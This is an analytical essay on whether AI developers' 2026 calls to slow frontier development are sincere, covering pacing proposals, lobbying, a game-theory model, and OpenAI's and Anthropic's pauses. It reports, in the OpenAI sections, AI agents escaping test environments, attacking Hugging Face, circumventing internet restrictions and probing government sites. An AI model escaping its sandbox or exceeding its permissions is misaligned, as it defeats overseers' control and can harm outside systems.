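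Anthropic sued. In August a federal district court largely agreed with the company, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the conflict could significantly harm its reputation however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

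Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, or 0.6 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The larger danger was that businesses would avoid a supplier the government had called a security risk. Revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third, so that has not visibly happened, though revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute.

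There are also commercial reasons to refuse. AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, and some of Anthropic's might have left if it had agreed. Foreign customers may prefer a supplier that limits what the US government can do with its models. A company could also reasonably worry about being blamed if an unreliable model controlled a weapon. If managers saw a 10 percent chance that the designation would cost $10 billion in profit, the expected loss was $1 billion, and keeping a few hundred valuable employees could be worth that much.

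Even so, a purely commercial company would probably have looked for a compromise before letting the dispute reach the president, because the possible losses were large and hard to predict. The refusal is stronger evidence of safety-relevant intent than any warning in the prospectus. It shows that Anthropic is willing to lose money over how a customer uses AI. It doesn't show whether Anthropic would also delay a more capable model that it considered dangerous, which would cost much more.

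## Calls by AI developers to slow down while their spending rises

Anthropic signed most of its largest compute contracts in 2026, the year its chief executive began asking the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI raised its spending plans a few months before its leaders proposed limits on how capable AI may become. Many critics conclude that the calls are insincere, a complaint they also made in 2023.

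### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and they asked governments to impose one if companies did not act quickly. Elon Musk signed the letter. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and he announced it in July.

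xAI had no model yet, so a pause at GPT-4's level would have held back OpenAI and cost Musk almost nothing. He may also have sincerely wanted a pause but expected none, which is how he explained himself that July. He did not even break the letter's terms, since xAI released its first model in November, after the six months would have ended, and it was weaker than GPT-4. No major developer paused. Musk's signature committed him to nothing, so it says little about his motives.

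In *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that leading developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability, though they did not call for a pause. Altman and Brockman raised the idea of agreed limits again three and a half years later.

### What the 2026 statements commit anyone to do

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It set the condition that the other leading developers take part, and Scientific American found that the call lacked specifics. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. A week later, on 28 July, employees of several developers published "Pacing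 the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Senior executives were among the signers, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, but its statement placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

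By September Dario Amodei thought that point had come, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could do catastrophic damage (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He writes that the 2023 pause "made little sense" because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the call. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing does not mean stopping.

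Two more detailed plans appeared on 30 November. Amodei outlined a law that would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to AI's capability relative to people, measured by perplexity, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one.

| Statement | What its authors must do | Conditions |
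|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, July | Nothing | The signers want tools for a slowdown that may never be needed |
| Amodei, September | Anthropic must give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access | None for the evaluators; limits on the pace of progress depend on other companies and governments |
| Altman, Hassabis and Musk, September | Nothing specific | Their support came without a timetable |
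| Amodei, November | For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic must keep it out of research on improving future models | None, though Anthropic calls the wait an experiment; the longer wait would need a law |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Nothing yet | Other developers must agree on the limits |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but without a test for when control is being surrendered, nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its word.

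None of the statements commits anyone to buy fewer chips. A developer can use more compute for safety research, monitoring or serving customers while slowing its work on capabilities, so rising budgets don't contradict the calls to slow down. But the contracts already signed make a long slowdown harder to afford.

Developers' stated plans are also partly at odds. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from 21 September, OpenAI called for shared international standards. The first goal it listed was to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. Such a system could make AI safer, but it would also speed up the process Amodei wants to slow.

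### Regulatory capture, advertising and collusion

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them so that the rules protect them from competition. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the term for Amodei's November plan. The charge is plausible partly because Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for pacing, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf's objection to letting companies police themselves holds even if Amodei is sincere.

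Safety rules also tend to have fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost $200 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.3 percent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, while a rival with $1 billion of revenue would pay 20 percent. The rules could be even harder on developers of open-weight models, who can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic was absent from a July letter defending open models. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated banning them but wanted a crackdown on companies that train models on a rival's outputs at industrial scale.

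Regulatory capture explains a general enthusiasm for regulation better than it explains the details of Amodei's plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from being sued. A company seeking protection would normally want one weak national rule and immunity for anyone who followed it. A waiting period would also set the leader back more than its rivals. If Anthropic is three months ahead and must wait three months before using its best model for research, a rival may catch up.

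Another suspicion is that the warnings are free advertising for powerful products. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* describes Anthropic's warnings and withheld models as a marketing flywheel leading to a share sale. The timing supports this suspicion, since Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it issued its June warning.

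A warning can be true even if it helps sell a product. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* finds that Anthropic was right to warn and had understated the risks. METR, which had access to the company, later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If the warnings were only advertising, Anthropic would probably tone them down when they became a liability. Constellation Research says the company did retreat from talk of AI replacing workers once the public grew angry. But Amodei's calls to slow down became more specific between June and November, even though they invited regulation that could cost Anthropic money.

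A third accusation came in court on 18 September, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI). The subscribers alleged that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. Such an agreement would make economic sense for the developers, because research and training compute is one of their largest expenses. If all the leading developers trained fewer models, each could cut its costs sharply without falling behind, and customers would get worse products than competition would have given them.

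But American antitrust law requires an agreement, and leaders praising one another's essays does not necessarily amount to one. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support, and he openly asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, which cartels seldom do. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver, and most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption. Still, the suit exposes a real problem with the evidence, because an enforced slowdown could appeal equally to companies that fear AI and companies that want to save money.

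### Why a sincere firm may still race

Suppose two developers each choose either to pace, by slowing their work on capabilities, or to race. The table shows how much one developer values each outcome, counting everything it cares about, including profit and safety. The other developer has the same payoffs.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 4 | 0 |
| Firm races | 3 | 2 |

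Both firms do best if both pace. But a firm that paces alone gets 0, because its rival takes its customers and builds the dangerous system anyway. If the firm thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, the two choices are worth

pacing: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Pacing is better than racing only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above two thirds. At *p* = 0.5, racing is worth 2.5 and pacing is worth 2, so even a firm that would much prefer a slowdown should race.

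In this version of the game, trust is enough to solve the problem. If embedded evaluators could confirm that the rival was keeping its word, and this raised *p* to 0.8, pacing would be worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. More competitors make trust harder. If there were four rivals and any one of them could spoil the slowdown by racing, the probability that all four would pace would have to be above two thirds. If their decisions were independent, each would have to pace with a probability of about 90 percent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Treasury told the developers in September "We can't pause", because China would not.

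If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would take most of the market, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every *p*. Each firm then races even if it is certain that its rival will pace, and both end up with 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and evaluators alone can't fix it. Both firms would still prefer an enforced limit, which would give them 4 each. A penalty of more than 2 for racing would make pacing the better choice whatever the rival did.

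The same payoffs could apply to two firms that care only about profit. Each might earn 4 if both pace themselves, because they save on training runs, and 2 if both race, because competition wastes money. Without a binding rule, these firms would race while lobbying for one, as sincere firms would. Observers therefore can't determine a firm's motives from its racing or its support for binding rules.

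Slowing down alone reveals more about a firm's intentions. A firm that slows down while expecting its rivals to race gives up 2 in either version of the game, and a purely commercial firm would have no reason to do that. But even a sincere firm would do it only if its own restraint made the world noticeably safer. If it believes a rival will build the same system a few months later, it may see no point in the sacrifice. Rivals do sometimes accept what a firm refuses. When Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept them, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

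### OpenAI's pauses and delayed release

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its most advanced work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks and covered only some reinforcement learning.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a test environment got around restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its latest models, and using them internally with tools, until 1 October. It also abandoned the training run in which the escape occurred. ChatGPT and its paid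 service for software developers kept running, so the pause did not directly reduce revenue.

Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but OpenAI has not given a figure. If its research and training compute cost $20 billion a year, 11 days of it would be worth about $600 million, and the loss would be smaller if OpenAI used the chips for something else. A purely commercial firm would pay $600 million to avoid a 3 percent chance of a $20 billion loss. After the Hugging Face attack, with regulators watching and customers deciding whether to trust its agents, OpenAI could reasonably have thought the risk was at least that high. The pause therefore doesn't necessarily show that OpenAI put safety before profit.

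The September pause is somewhat better evidence than the August one, because OpenAI judged the escape less serious than the earlier attack but stopped more of its work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also said before the pause that no developer could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped for voluntary slowdowns (Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). But OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), so the timing also fits a company worried mainly about its reputation.

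Three days later OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because, although it had become more persistent at its tasks, OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so an ordinary software company would probably have delayed it too.

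### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its security and safety work was not ready. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company used the time to move people to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

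Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's argument that a six-week training delay is substantial because American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay used up nearly half of it. That makes it a larger sacrifice than OpenAI's 11 days, and Anthropic had no new scandal to contain.

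Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for the delay. Better security protects its models from theft, and the company had been short of compute, so chips that were not pretraining a new model could serve paying customers. Outsiders also can't check the original schedule, so they don't know whether training would have started in November. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading has many causes, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss. The delay is moderate evidence that Anthropic will give up some speed for safety, and it would be stronger evidence if an evaluator confirmed the dates.

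The 14-day wait is much weaker evidence. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes for the sake of argument that AI, once it starts improving itself, needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits would add up to 84 days. The true delay would be shorter, because older models could continue the research during each wait.

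Amodei suggested in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Over six generations, the legal wait he proposes would add up to between 360 and 540 days, which is close to that, while Anthropic's voluntary wait would fall far short. The game explains why a sincere firm might offer to wait 14 days on its own but 90 if its rivals had to do the same. But a commercial firm could also accept a 14-day wait, particularly if it would have spent that time testing the new model anyway.

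### Letting evaluators in

Embedded evaluators cost little money, and a company might invite them simply to reassure customers and investors. The White House also recommended similar steps in an agreement with the industry. The commitment is more informative than this suggests because it is riskier for a dishonest developer than for an honest one, much as education in Spence's model is harder for less able workers. Evaluators with employee-like access could discover that a developer had broken its promises, and Amodei wants them to report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.

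How much the evaluators' access shows about Anthropic's intentions depends on the contract. If Anthropic could end that access or veto what the evaluators publish, even a company with something to hide could let them in. METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress is an early sign that evaluators can publish uncomfortable results, though it may have pleased investors. A report that Anthropic had missed one of its own safety commitments would be a harder test of whether they can.

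### Lobbying over particular bills

A company risks almost nothing by calling for regulation in general, but its position on a particular bill can be compared with its interests. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he favored a licensing agency for powerful AI. In 2024, however, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans, and said Congress should set the rules instead. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill although it would have applied to xAI. The governor vetoed it.

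OpenAI's opposition is evidence that it was unwilling to accept that bill's burdens, but it doesn't show that its leaders wanted no rules. A company that sincerely wanted regulation could reasonably have preferred one national law to fifty state ones, though this argument is less convincing when Congress is unlikely to pass one. Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without a federal replacement, even though blocking them would have spared Anthropic some regulation. A purely commercial firm would probably have supported the attempt or stayed silent.

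Other positions are weaker evidence of motive. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). They could allow more time for safety work by slowing Chinese developers, but they would also weaken Anthropic's competitors. Political donations are equally hard to interpret by their size. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, about 0.06 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's November plan, had earlier helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws. He donated personally, not on behalf of OpenAI, and he may have changed his mind or, like OpenAI in 2024, may want only federal rules.

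Support for a law is also better evidence of what a developer wants when the law might pass. In September President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes", so developers could ask for binding limits with little fear of getting them. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, which makes a law more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. If Congress drafts a bill with a 90-day wait and real penalties, each developer will have to decide whether to support it, propose exceptions or quietly pay lobbyists to weaken it.
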